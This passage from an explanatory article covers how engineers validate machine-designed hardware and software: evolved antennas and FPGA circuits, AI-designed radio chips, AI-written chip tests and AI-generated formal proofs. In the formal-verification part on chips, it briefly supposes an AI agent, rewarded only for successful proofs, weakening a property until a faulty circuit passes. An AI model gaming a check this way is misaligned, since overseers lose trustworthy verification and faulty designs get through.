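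| Gain within 40 degrees of the axis | No requirement | At least −5 dBic |
| Shape | Four identical arms, which could branch | One arm without branches |
| Third penalty in the score | Number of directions below the minimum | Unevenness of the gain around the axis |

The team ruled out branches because it had struggled to build branching antennas precisely enough. It added the penalty for unevenness because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, and an uneven antenna would make the signal rise and fall with each turn.

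The team expressed its priorities as numbers in the revised gain penalty. At 60 degrees from the axis, the target gain was 2 dBic, although the specification required only 0. A design with 1 dBic at the transmitting frequency missed the target by 1, and a weight of 3 made the penalty 3. Below 0 dBic, each further decibel counted three times as much, so a design with −1 dBic had a penalty of 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 before weighting and 15 after. At 20 degrees, where the mission needed less, the same −1 dBic gave a weighted penalty of only 2, because the weight there was 0.4.

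The computer had taken about 10 hours to produce the initial design, according to a NASA release that SpaceNews carried. After the change of orbit, the team took about four weeks to modify the software, evolve a new antenna and build a prototype. Engineers then measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and confirmed that it met the new requirements. The mission launched on 22 March 2006 with this antenna among others. Linden and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space and report that it worked throughout the mission.

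They also compared evolved antennas with the contractor's, which had four wires wound into a helix, on a mock-up of the satellite. Two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each kind 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the contractor's about five. This comparison comes from the evolved antenna's own designers, who don't say whether the contractor had a chance to redesign the helix for the new orbit. The published measurements for a mixed pair also used a different evolved antenna from the one that flew. These weaknesses don't affect validation, because the claim that the antenna met the mission's needs depends on the chamber tests and the flight.

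### What the antenna's designers understood

The antenna looks like a bent paper clip. Linden and colleagues describe its structure as unusual and organic-looking, and think an expert would have been unlikely to produce it. The team does not explain the individual bends, and nobody had reasons for them in advance.

The engineers understood how wires radiate. Electromagnetic theory is more than a century old, and a simulator that applies it can calculate the current in each piece of wire and the resulting signal in every direction. To find out what a particular bend did, an engineer could straighten it in the simulator and recalculate the gain. But they had no simple principle that would have led a person to the shape.

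The engineers used the same theory to decide what to test. Gain changes fairly smoothly with direction for an antenna that is only a few wavelengths across, so samples every five degrees are good evidence about the directions in between. Temperature hardly matters, since a copper wire lengthens by only about 0.2% when it warms by 100 degrees. The satellite's metal body affects the signal, so there is good reason to measure the antennas on a mock-up.

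The designers did not trust their simulator completely. For a later antenna, meant for a NASA communications satellite, they set the target gain slightly above the specification because "simulation is never completely accurate". They also tested the best design in a second, more accurate simulator before building it, and the laboratory results largely agreed with the simulation.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

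About a decade before the ST5 launch, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran an evolutionary search that tested every candidate circuit on a real chip, without a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is made up of small cells with functions and connections that software can configure.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit that would output a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for another. The tones were square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, so the input stayed high for 500 or 50 microseconds at a time. A clock to time the input would have made the task easy, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. The search could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, each of which responds within a few billionths of a second. Many people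 thought the task was impossible.

Each candidate was encoded as the 1,800 bits that configured those 100 cells, and each generation had 50 candidates. The computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. At five seconds per candidate, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

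Earlier attempts failed because the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise it. Thompson also had to calibrate the formula so that a wire running straight from input to output would score zero. Without the calibration, tiny differences in how the equipment measured the two tones gave this useless circuit a positive score, and the search got stuck on it.

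By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, it produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. After about 4,100 generations, its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing every path that led to the output eliminated about half of the 100. A program then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection by which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

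### Heat, cold and other chips

The chip had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Changing the temperature raised or lowered the frequencies at which the output switched. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment, and when it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone became unsteady too.

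When Thompson loaded the circuit into another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same type.

Thompson found that the circuit's performance declined gradually outside a range of 10 degrees, and he thought that nobody could reasonably expect more from a circuit that the search had never tested outside that range. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, exaggerates the problem by stating that the circuit worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory.

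Other evolved circuits have been more fragile. Researchers at Bell Labs found in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) that the frequencies of their evolved circuits depended on temperature and on the individual piece of silicon. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit on a modern chip to produce a set number of pulses per second, then loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. Two gave no output and the third gave a completely different frequency. Their simple hand-designed oscillator ran on all four chips, at frequencies within 6% of one another. On the original chip, the evolved circuit produced about the right number of pulses but at irregular intervals, because the score counted pulses over one second without checking their spacing.

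*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a tone discriminator, Thompson's own task, evolved on the same modern family of chips.

### How the circuit told the tones apart

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, spent months analysing the original circuit. Gordon and Bentley report that the pair called its workings "bizarre" and never fully understood some of its mechanisms.

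The most surprising result was that the circuit showed no activity while it was supposedly timing its input. Within 20 billionths of a second of the input going high, the circuit's feedback loops settled into a fixed state and stayed there until the input went low. Within another 200 billionths of a second, the output was correct. So the circuit somehow responded to how long the input had been high, although nothing had been switching during that time. Thompson and Layzell looked for activity by measuring power consumption, routing internal signals to the outside of the chip, and building a small detector for pulses too short to observe directly, but they found none.

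They could explain what happened afterwards. When the input went low, one part of the circuit began to oscillate in a way that depended on how long the input had been high. Two other parts turned this difference into a steady output. This depended on very precise delays along a few connections, and the unconnected cells were all on or next to those connections. Interfering with the cells had much the same effect as changing the delays in a simulation.

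The researchers could not find the memory itself. The circuit did not work in a digital simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate small chips, so it must have relied on some property of the original type of chip. Their best guess was that a small unintended capacitance slowly charged or discharged while the input was high.

Circuits with feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour with no outside disturbance. A search that tests each candidate for five seconds cannot detect this, and even a month of testing might not. Although their explanation did not locate the circuit's memory, Thompson and Layzell could tell that a slow build-up to such a change was very unlikely, because every high input returned the whole circuit to the same fixed state, at least a thousand times a second.

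### Evolving circuits for a range of conditions

In the 1997 paper, Thompson planned to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a candidate would score well only if it worked on all of them. Thompson published a later version of this experiment in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson listed seven things that affected the circuit: temperature, power supply, variations in manufacturing, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and position on the chip. Thompson then evolved the population from the original experiment further on five chips kept at the extremes of these conditions. Robust circuits evolved in four of five cases.

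Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, also tested candidates across these conditions, but gave the circuits a 6 MHz clock signal that they could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly. It therefore no longer depended on unknown properties of the silicon, although the search had no explicit rule against using them. The wider tests probably explain much of this, because a circuit that has to work on five chips gains little from properties that differ between them. But the clock also made the task far easier to solve by ordinary digital means, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

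Success at the extremes is decent evidence, though not a guarantee, of success in between when behaviour changes gradually, as Thompson's circuit did with temperature. A circuit that works at 20 °C and at 40 °C will probably work at 30 °C. Multiplication is different, because a circuit that gets 5 × 6 right may still get 5 × 7 wrong. Gordon and Bentley describe attempts by Miller and Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. When the search scored candidates on only some of the 64 possible pairs of inputs, the resulting circuits did not multiply correctly in general, even when the search used a new random selection for each generation.

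### Known physics and properties nobody specified

The evolved circuit's tests were more realistic than the antenna's, because the search tried every candidate circuit on real hardware, while the search for the antenna used a simulation. But the antenna was much easier to rely on under the conditions in which it would be used.

The search for the antenna could exploit only what was in the simulator. The simulated effects came from well-established theory, but the search could also have exploited mistakes in the simulator, as other searches have done. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza and colleagues evolved many circuits in simulation that they could not build, partly because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. A design that depends on such a mistake will usually fail when engineers build and measure it, so the antenna could have failed the chamber test.

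A test on the original chip could not independently check Thompson's circuit, because the search had already selected the circuit for passing that test. If the circuit depended on a quirk of that chip, it would still pass because the quirk was present. Only a test on another chip or at another temperature could reveal the dependence. In terms of the reference model, the environment assumptions W included an unwritten assumption that the silicon behaves exactly as it does in this corner of this chip.

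Engineers who design digital circuits by hand avoid this problem by treating each cell as a perfect logic gate and waiting for its output to settle before using it. The manufacturer guarantees that every chip of the type will behave this way over a stated range of temperatures and voltages, so the circuit should work on all of them. These rules leave some of the silicon's capabilities unused. Thompson's circuit was remarkably small because the search was not bound by these rules, but the manufacturer's guarantee therefore didn't cover it. According to Whitley and colleagues, most work on evolved hardware now relies on simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on any copy of a device.

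Testing over a wider range removed the circuit's dependence on the conditions Thompson had listed, but it could not remove dependence on a condition nobody had thought of. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator in which one circuit instead acted as a radio, picking up a signal from a nearby computer and passing it on as its own output. Five chips at five temperatures would all have passed the test if they had been in the same room as the computer. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) adds that Bird and Layzell found it difficult to work out how the genuine oscillators functioned.

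Thompson did not need to understand the circuit to draw up a useful list of test conditions, but he did need to understand chips. Someone who knew only that the device had to tell two tones apart would have had no reason to vary the supply voltage or move the circuit to another corner of the chip.

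## Chips designed by AI

Engineers at Princeton University have designed radio chips with a search much like the one that produced the ST5 antenna. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues described the method in *Nature Communications* in 2024. For digital chips, AI agents now write the code that describes the circuit and often the tests for it. If an agent misreads the specification, the same mistake can end up in both.

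### Radio chips made of tiles

A radio chip contains metal structures called *passives*, which split signals, filter out unwanted frequencies or carry power between parts of the circuit. At very high frequencies, the exact shape of the metal determines what it does. Engineers normally start with a textbook shape, such as a coil or a line with a side branch, and adjust its dimensions.

The Princeton group works backwards from the behaviour, which is called *inverse design*. An engineer specifies, for each frequency, how much of a signal should pass between the structure's connections and how much should bounce back (the S-parameters). A computer divides the available area into square tiles and looks for a pattern of metal and empty tiles that behaves this way. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles has 2^324 possible patterns, or about 10^97, so the computer cannot try them all.

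Full electromagnetic simulation is too slow to score every candidate. The group therefore used a neural network to predict each pattern's S-parameters and an evolutionary algorithm to vary the patterns, as *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* explains. Such networks can be orders of magnitude faster than full simulation, according to *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026). As with the antenna, tests of the finished design would expose a pattern chosen because of a wrong prediction.

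Karahan and colleagues manufactured a few of the designs and found that they worked. *Deep learning enabled generalized synthesis* reports a compact amplifier whose gain stays within 3 dB of its peak, a factor of two in power, from 23.6 to 37.3 GHz. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites another Princeton amplifier that keeps its output power within 3 dB from 30 to 94 GHz. Sengupta says in Electronics For You's *AI driven design of advanced wireless chips* that people remain essential because the AI sometimes generates flawed configurations as well as efficient ones.

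Later work extends the method to more of the chip. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* covers the arrangement of the circuit as well as the metal. A paper the group presented in 2026 offers control over a design's style, "from classical to non-intuitive". Other researchers use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to produce layouts with several layers of metal.

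The tiled patterns look like QR codes. Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that such structures are known to work but that how they work "has received little study". If one performs differently after manufacture, engineers have no established way to find out why.

This is less worrying for a passive component than for most designs. A passive component has no program or switches, and it responds in proportion to the signal it receives. Its S-parameters therefore describe nearly everything it does at its connections, and an engineer can measure them across the whole frequency band. Thompson's evolved circuit had feedback loops, so it could not be characterised this way. Engineers still need to repeat the measurements at different temperatures and on several chips, and they may miss interference with neighbouring parts.

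### A language model reads the layouts

Zhou and Sengupta tested whether a language model could explain the patterns. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 22 layouts as text, with one symbol for metal and another for empty tiles. Without a calculator or simulator, the model had to trace the connections in each layout, describe it as an ordinary circuit, and predict its impedance (how strongly it opposes a signal) from 20 to 100 GHz.

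The model traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts. On the eight that a genetic algorithm had designed, its impedance predictions had an average error of 0.30, while guessing 50 ohms every time gave 0.76. The predicted features were about 16% too low in frequency. Its estimates of the frequency each design was meant for were within 15% for all three 80 GHz designs but for none of the five 40 GHz designs.

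The researchers then simulated the circuits the model had described and found that most of the error came from the descriptions, not the arithmetic. An engineer can check an explanation this way, but not a bare prediction.

In a second experiment, the model tried to repair seven designs that had failed their specifications. It could change at most twelve tiles and request five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. So its explanations were good enough to guide repairs, though too inaccurate to replace the simulator.

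The model's average error on five random patterns was 0.15, lower than on the designed ones. It evidently didn't need to recognise a designer's plan, since the random patterns had none. It applied ordinary circuit theory to the metal in each pattern. Some layouts that look meaningless to people may therefore have explanations in familiar terms that nobody has taken the time to work out.

### From specification to silicon

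Digital chips are harder to test because they store information, so their response can depend on every input they have received since they were switched on. Engineers build them in stages and check each stage. The stages below follow *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | What it contains | Typical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Functions, connections, and limits on speed, power and area | Review |
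| Circuit description | Code that states what the chip stores and how this changes at each tick of its clock | Simulation, formal verification |
| Netlist | Logic gates and the connections between them | Comparison with the circuit description, timing analysis |
| Layout | The position of every component and wire | Manufacturing rules, comparison with the netlist |
| Finished chip | Silicon | Tests of function, speed and power |

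For simulation, engineers write a *testbench*, a program that feeds inputs to the circuit and compares the outputs with expected values. For formal verification, they write properties such as "every request gets a reply within four clock ticks". Software tries to prove each property or find a sequence of inputs that violates it.

Engineers have long accepted a machine-generated design in the middle of this flow. Software turns the circuit description into a netlist of perhaps millions of gates, which nobody reads. In an *equivalence check*, another program proves that the netlist behaves identically to the description. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same safeguard for netlists that AI agents have optimized. If the check fails, the next stage rejects the netlist. The safeguard works because the circuit description is a precise reference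 that people can read.

When an AI agent writes the circuit description itself, it often starts from a specification in English, and there may be no precise reference to compare the result with. Liu and colleagues counted 115 systems in which AI agents do some part of chip design, only one of them from 2023.

*ChipOmni* (2026) describes a mistake an AI agent made while designing an adder for two 64-bit numbers. The agent's first version split each number into four slices, added the matching slices separately, and then summed the results as if every slice had the same place value. In decimal, this is like working out 12 + 34 as 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6, then giving the answer as 10. Numbers small enough to fit in the lowest slice would still have been added correctly, so a test that used only small numbers could have missed the error. The agent's verification step caught it, and the agent rewrote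 the adder.

Timing mistakes are harder to remove. In *Veri-Sure* (2026), 13 designs remained wrong after an AI system repeatedly checked and repaired them. Ten of them had faults in timing or sequence, such as a signal arriving one tick late.

### When one model writes the design and the test

Chip companies traditionally have different people write the design and its tests. But in *Academia x Industry* (2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, New York University and Stanford report many cases where AI generated both. Liu and colleagues describe a commercial Synopsys product that generates the circuit description and then the testbenches for its parts.

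A model that writes both a circuit and its test may misinterpret the specification the same way in both. If the agent that wrote the faulty adder had also calculated the expected answers slice by slice, the expected answer would have been 10 and the circuit would have passed.

Suppose a model designing a chip misreads one specification in 20. If a second reader writes the test and makes mistakes equally often but independently, both will misread only one specification in 400, and even then their misreadings may differ. If the same model writes the test, the design and the test could share a misreading for nearly one specification in 20. More tests from that model would not help, because they would all check for the same wrong behavior.

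Tests can also miss errors even when they don't repeat the designer's mistake. *ChipArc* (2026) examined 448 AI-written designs for the CVDP benchmark and found that at least 31 did not work correctly. One circuit for receiving network packets flagged every valid packet as an error. A stopwatch had passed its only test run by luck, since it failed 21 of 40 runs with different random inputs. Its chance of passing ten independent runs was about 1 in 1,700.

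ChipArc measured how good the tests were by making small deliberate changes to the designs and counting how many altered versions the tests rejected. CVDP's tests rejected 74% of the altered versions that behaved differently from the original, compared with 93% for another benchmark, ChipBench. Six of CVDP's test programs could not reject any design, including one that compared its model of the correct behaviour with itself.

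### What independence would require

The most important step is to get the expected answers from a source other than the language model. *AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for registers, the small stores through which software controls a circuit. A register map lists each register's address, its value after a reset, and which parts software may change. An ordinary program converts this map into expected values, so the language model selects what to test but not which register values are correct.

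With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80.9% of AgentDV's runnable tests passed on average, and they exercised 74.5% of the lines of circuit code. These figures don't show how many bugs the tests would catch. The designs were presumed to be correct, so a test that checks nothing would pass. A test can also run a line of code without checking its result. Deliberate faults, like those in ChipArc, measure bug detection better. The register map also covers only part of a circuit's behaviour, and Goli and colleagues call their method a first layer.

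Using a different model, or a person who hasn't seen the design, would also help. But two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, and even independent readers can't determine what an unclear specification means. In *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026), an AI system failed on six designs. In three cases the benchmark's tests contradicted its specification, so a design that followed the specification could not pass. In another, the specification had two reasonable readings, and an audit of the system's interpretation could not detect the problem because both readings fit the text.

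*SpecLoop* (2026) looks for such gaps by having a model write a specification for an existing circuit and then rebuild the circuit from the specification alone. If an equivalence check finds that the two circuits differ, the specification may be wrong or ambiguous, or the model may have misread it. A match can show that the specification describes the circuit precisely, but not that anybody needs the circuit.

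Formal verification removes the risk of testing too few inputs, but someone still has to choose which properties to prove. In *From Language to Logic* (2026), a model wrote properties from English specifications and revised them when a proof failed. For 101 specifications, the checker showed that at least one property was false, and the model fully corrected only 20 of these. A proof can fail because either the property or the circuit is wrong. An agent rewarded only for successful proofs could weaken the property until a faulty circuit satisfied it.

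Independent checks take time, but chip makers have a strong reason to use them. Correcting a finished chip usually means a *respin*, in which the company changes the design and manufactures it again. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) expresses the expected delivery time as the time for the first attempt plus the delay from each possible setback multiplied by its probability. Suppose the first attempt takes 30 weeks and has a 50% chance of needing a respin that adds 20 weeks. The expected total is 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 weeks. If four more weeks of checking cut that chance to 20%, the total falls to 34 + 0.2 × 20 = 38 weeks.

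### How often chips work the first time

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, conducted with Wilson Research Group, surveyed 604 people, of whom 320 worked on chips with a fixed design and 284 on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs, the type Thompson used). Only 5% of the first group reported that their chip was ready for production without a respin, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure had historically been around 30%, according to Siemens's Harry Foster in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Of the FPGA group who answered the question, 98% said that at least one significant bug had reached production.

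The fall is large but should be interpreted with care. If everyone in the first group answered, 5% is only 16 people. Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are rough. Many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complex. Some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins, so a respin isn't always a surprise. Siemens also sells verification tools, although it warns against treating its results as proof of any single cause.

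In Siemens EDA's survey *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI for verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated into their work. The survey doesn't show whether AI has made chips better or worse.

It is also unclear how many faults come from bad specifications. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering that the 2024 survey attributed 70% of respins to "design errors due to changes in the spec", which combines design errors with specification changes. Another Synopsys engineer, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*, put specification issues, including misreadings, at "something like 60-plus percent". But Foster wrote after the 2022 survey that design errors were the leading cause of functional flaws, and that changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications were a common complaint.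 These accounts may describe many of the same faults, since an engineer who misreads a specification makes a design error.

*Challenges in the verification of MOSAIX ASIC for ALICE ITS3* (2026) classifies the errors that engineers found in simulation while developing a sensor chip for a particle physics experiment. Unclear or missing specifications accounted for 23% of the errors and forced the team to redesign parts of its tests. The chip's basic circuit description accounted for 38%. One chip can't establish the industry-wide share, but these figures suggest that specification faults are common but not the majority.

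Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products that fail when hardware, software and power management interact in real operation, even though their parts are correct and their formal properties pass. Different teams may hold the assumptions behind these interactions, and sometimes nobody states them until the chip arrives.

### Unfamiliar designs and human reviewers

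Chip researchers disagree about what happens when designs stop resembling anything people have built. Some hold that reviewers validate a design partly by recognising familiar patterns, so their usual methods fail when those patterns are missing. Lee, Zhang and colleagues make the related argument that engineers can't judge a design decision if they have never struggled with such decisions themselves. They have seen designers who could not explain why an AI's solution worked. They expect AI to be very useful in chip design, but want engineers to keep learning the fundamentals.

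Their evidence is professional experience, and they don't count how often unexplained designs are faulty. Zhou and Sengupta's experiment also weakens the claim that a strange appearance makes a design impossible to review, though only for small passive components. A processor with millions of gates, whose behavior depends on a long history of inputs, would be much harder to explain.

Supporters of machine-generated designs argue that they can be more regular than human ones, and so easier to verify, and that people miss bugs too. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) makes a broader case for letting AI invent the overall structure of processors. Sankaralingam, a researcher at NVIDIA, estimates that a human team seriously explores only 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation. His example of what people overlook is chips for running language models.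 Reading a prompt needs mostly computation, while writing the answer needs mostly memory bandwidth. Yet for years companies sold uniform chips for both, even though mixed designs could deliver 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput.

Sankaralingam also gave an AI system problems from published papers with the solutions removed. In 165 runs, it rediscovered the published solution 32% of the time and found a valid alternative 64% of the time. The model's training data may have included some of the solutions. Even if it did not, the results show that AI can find good ideas, but not that people can verify the resulting designs more easily.

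Whether a machine-generated design is regular depends on how the machine generates it. A program that fills in a fixed template produces the same structure every time, so engineers can check the template once. The Princeton search scores designs only on performance, and its layouts are irregular. To make designs easier to verify, engineers could add regularity to the score or restrict the search to approved building blocks, though the designs would probably perform somewhat worse.

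The claim that people miss bugs has much better support, since human engineers did much of the work on the chips in the Siemens survey and nearly all of those chips needed a respin. Human review is still worth keeping. If tests catch 74 of 100 faults and reviewers catch half of the rest, 13 faults escape instead of 26. Reviewers help most when they find the kinds of fault that the tests miss.

*GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers, finds that the most reliable workflows use simulators, formal tools or proof checkers to check the model's output independently, rather than depending on the model to be right. How far these checks can replace an understanding of the design depends on what the tools can compare the design with. A processor has to follow its instruction set, a detailed description of what every instruction must do, so engineers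 can test even a very strange processor against it. A controller for a new medical pump has no such reference until somebody who understands the pump and its patients writes one.

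## Software with machine-checked proofs, and the people who judge what was proved

Programs, like digital chips, have far more possible inputs than anyone can test. A proof can cover all of them, but proofs used to take so much work that very few programs had one. AI has recently made them much easier to produce. People still have to decide what to prove, and experiments suggest that they often can't tell what a formal specification permits.

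### What a proof covers

To prove that a program has some property, someone describes both in a formal language. The proof is a chain of steps from the definitions to the property. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows the rules of logic, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) therefore argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes something up, the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

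Suppose that the specification for a sorting program has one condition: of any two numbers in the output, the earlier one is no larger than the later one. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two numbers that could be in the wrong order, so the proof takes one step. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and that condition is also easy to get wrong:

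| What the specification requires | A program that still meets it | Output for the list 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in order | Returns an empty list | (empty) |
| In order, and every number in one list also occurs in the other | Drops repeated numbers | 1, 3 |
| The same, and both lists have the same length | Repeats the wrong number | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, and every number occurs as often in the output as in the input | Only programs that sort correctly | 1, 3, 3 |

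The last specification allows only one answer for any list of numbers, but it may still not be what the user needs. It permits a program that takes a week to run. If the program sorts customers by surname instead, a similar specification lets it put two Smiths in either order, although the shop may want the one who ordered first to stay first.

In the reference model's terms, the proof shows that P satisfies S, but only for a mathematical description of the machine or programming language. If that description allows whole numbers of any size, while the real processor returns to zero after 2^64 − 1, the program can fail in a way that the proof seemed to exclude. Most proved programs also depend on unproved code, for instance to read files or send messages.

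The kernel could contain a mistake too, but this is probably the smallest worry, because kernels are short and people can check the same proof with several of them. Slides from Lean (2026) list independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

Some projects publish a list of what their proofs don't check and readers must therefore trust. The Ethereum Foundation does this for proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes the official model of the RISC-V processor, the tools that translate that model and SP1's own rules into Lean, any later processing of the translated rules, and the statements of the theorems.

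### seL4 and the bugs in verified systems

The best-known proved program is seL4, an operating system kernel (the part that controls access to the processor and memory). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof in Isabelle that seL4's code does what its specification requires for every input. They stated that the proof assumed the correctness of the C compiler, a few hundred lines of assembly code, the startup code, and the hardware. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

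Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, put seL4 at about 8,700 lines of C and stress that experts spent years on the specification. The proof assumes a model of the processor that leaves out how long each instruction takes, so it can't rule out attacks such as Spectre, published in 2018, in which a program infers secrets from small differences in timing.

CompCert is a realistic C compiler with a proof in Rocq that it translates programs correctly. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of the field.

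A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with one another even when some crash or messages get lost. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

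Eleven of the bugs were in the unproved code that connected the proved parts to the operating system, the disk and the network. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs could make the tool accept incorrect code as verified when the proving software crashed. The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols themselves, which programmers of distributed systems find hardest to get right. The proofs therefore seem to have worked very well where they applied. The researchers searched only three research prototypes, so we can't tell from the counts how often verified systems fail.

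### AI-written proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this history of years of expert effort with a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), while verifying seL4 had taken about 20 person-years.

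The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of random and altered inputs to see whether it fails. Each library has small test programs that pass the inputs to some of its functions. Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of these tests into formal properties. Claude then had to prove that a test program exits normally on every permitted input, with no crash, failed assertion or memory-safety error. (An assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code and expects always to be true. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which attackers can often exploit to take control of a computer.) Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

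| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, the places where tests call the libraries | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs compiled for RISC-V, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory | Versions compiled for the x86 and Arm processors in most computers and phones |
| One thread | Faults that occur when several threads share data |
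| Crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that no assertion checks |

Such a proof could hold for a library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle without crashing. The proved properties also don't cover speed or data privacy, which users need. Some of the proofs don't apply to the version people had installed, because Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

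Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which are part of what the proofs leave out. A logic bug is behaviour that breaks the implicit rules of how a program should work, and it rarely causes the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. Researchers at Anthropic tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. But a model can miss some of these bugs, and searching for them requires some idea of the unwritten rules.

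The no-crash proofs are still valuable. According to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Fuzzing had tried only some of the possible inputs that the proofs had to cover.

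*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its title. OpenNET describes a typical case as about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. That is too much for anyone to read, but the proof-checking kernel checks every line, so people need to read only the properties, the model of RISC-V and Linux, and the other trusted parts, which are far shorter. Anthropic has published some of these parts and invited others to verify the work.

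The seL4 proof shows that the program does everything in a detailed specification, which is a much stronger property than not crashing, so the two figures don't mean that AI has reduced 20 person-years to a few weeks. In the AI project, though, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a method for compressing data, conforms to its published standard, which is closer to what was proved about seL4.

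### Proofs about x86 programs and Signal

Other groups have used AI to prove things about compiled programs, which avoids having to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what two security companies believe is the first published proof to cover the complete behaviour of an ordinary Linux program on a 64-bit x86 processor. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. Human experts guided the AI models in this project.

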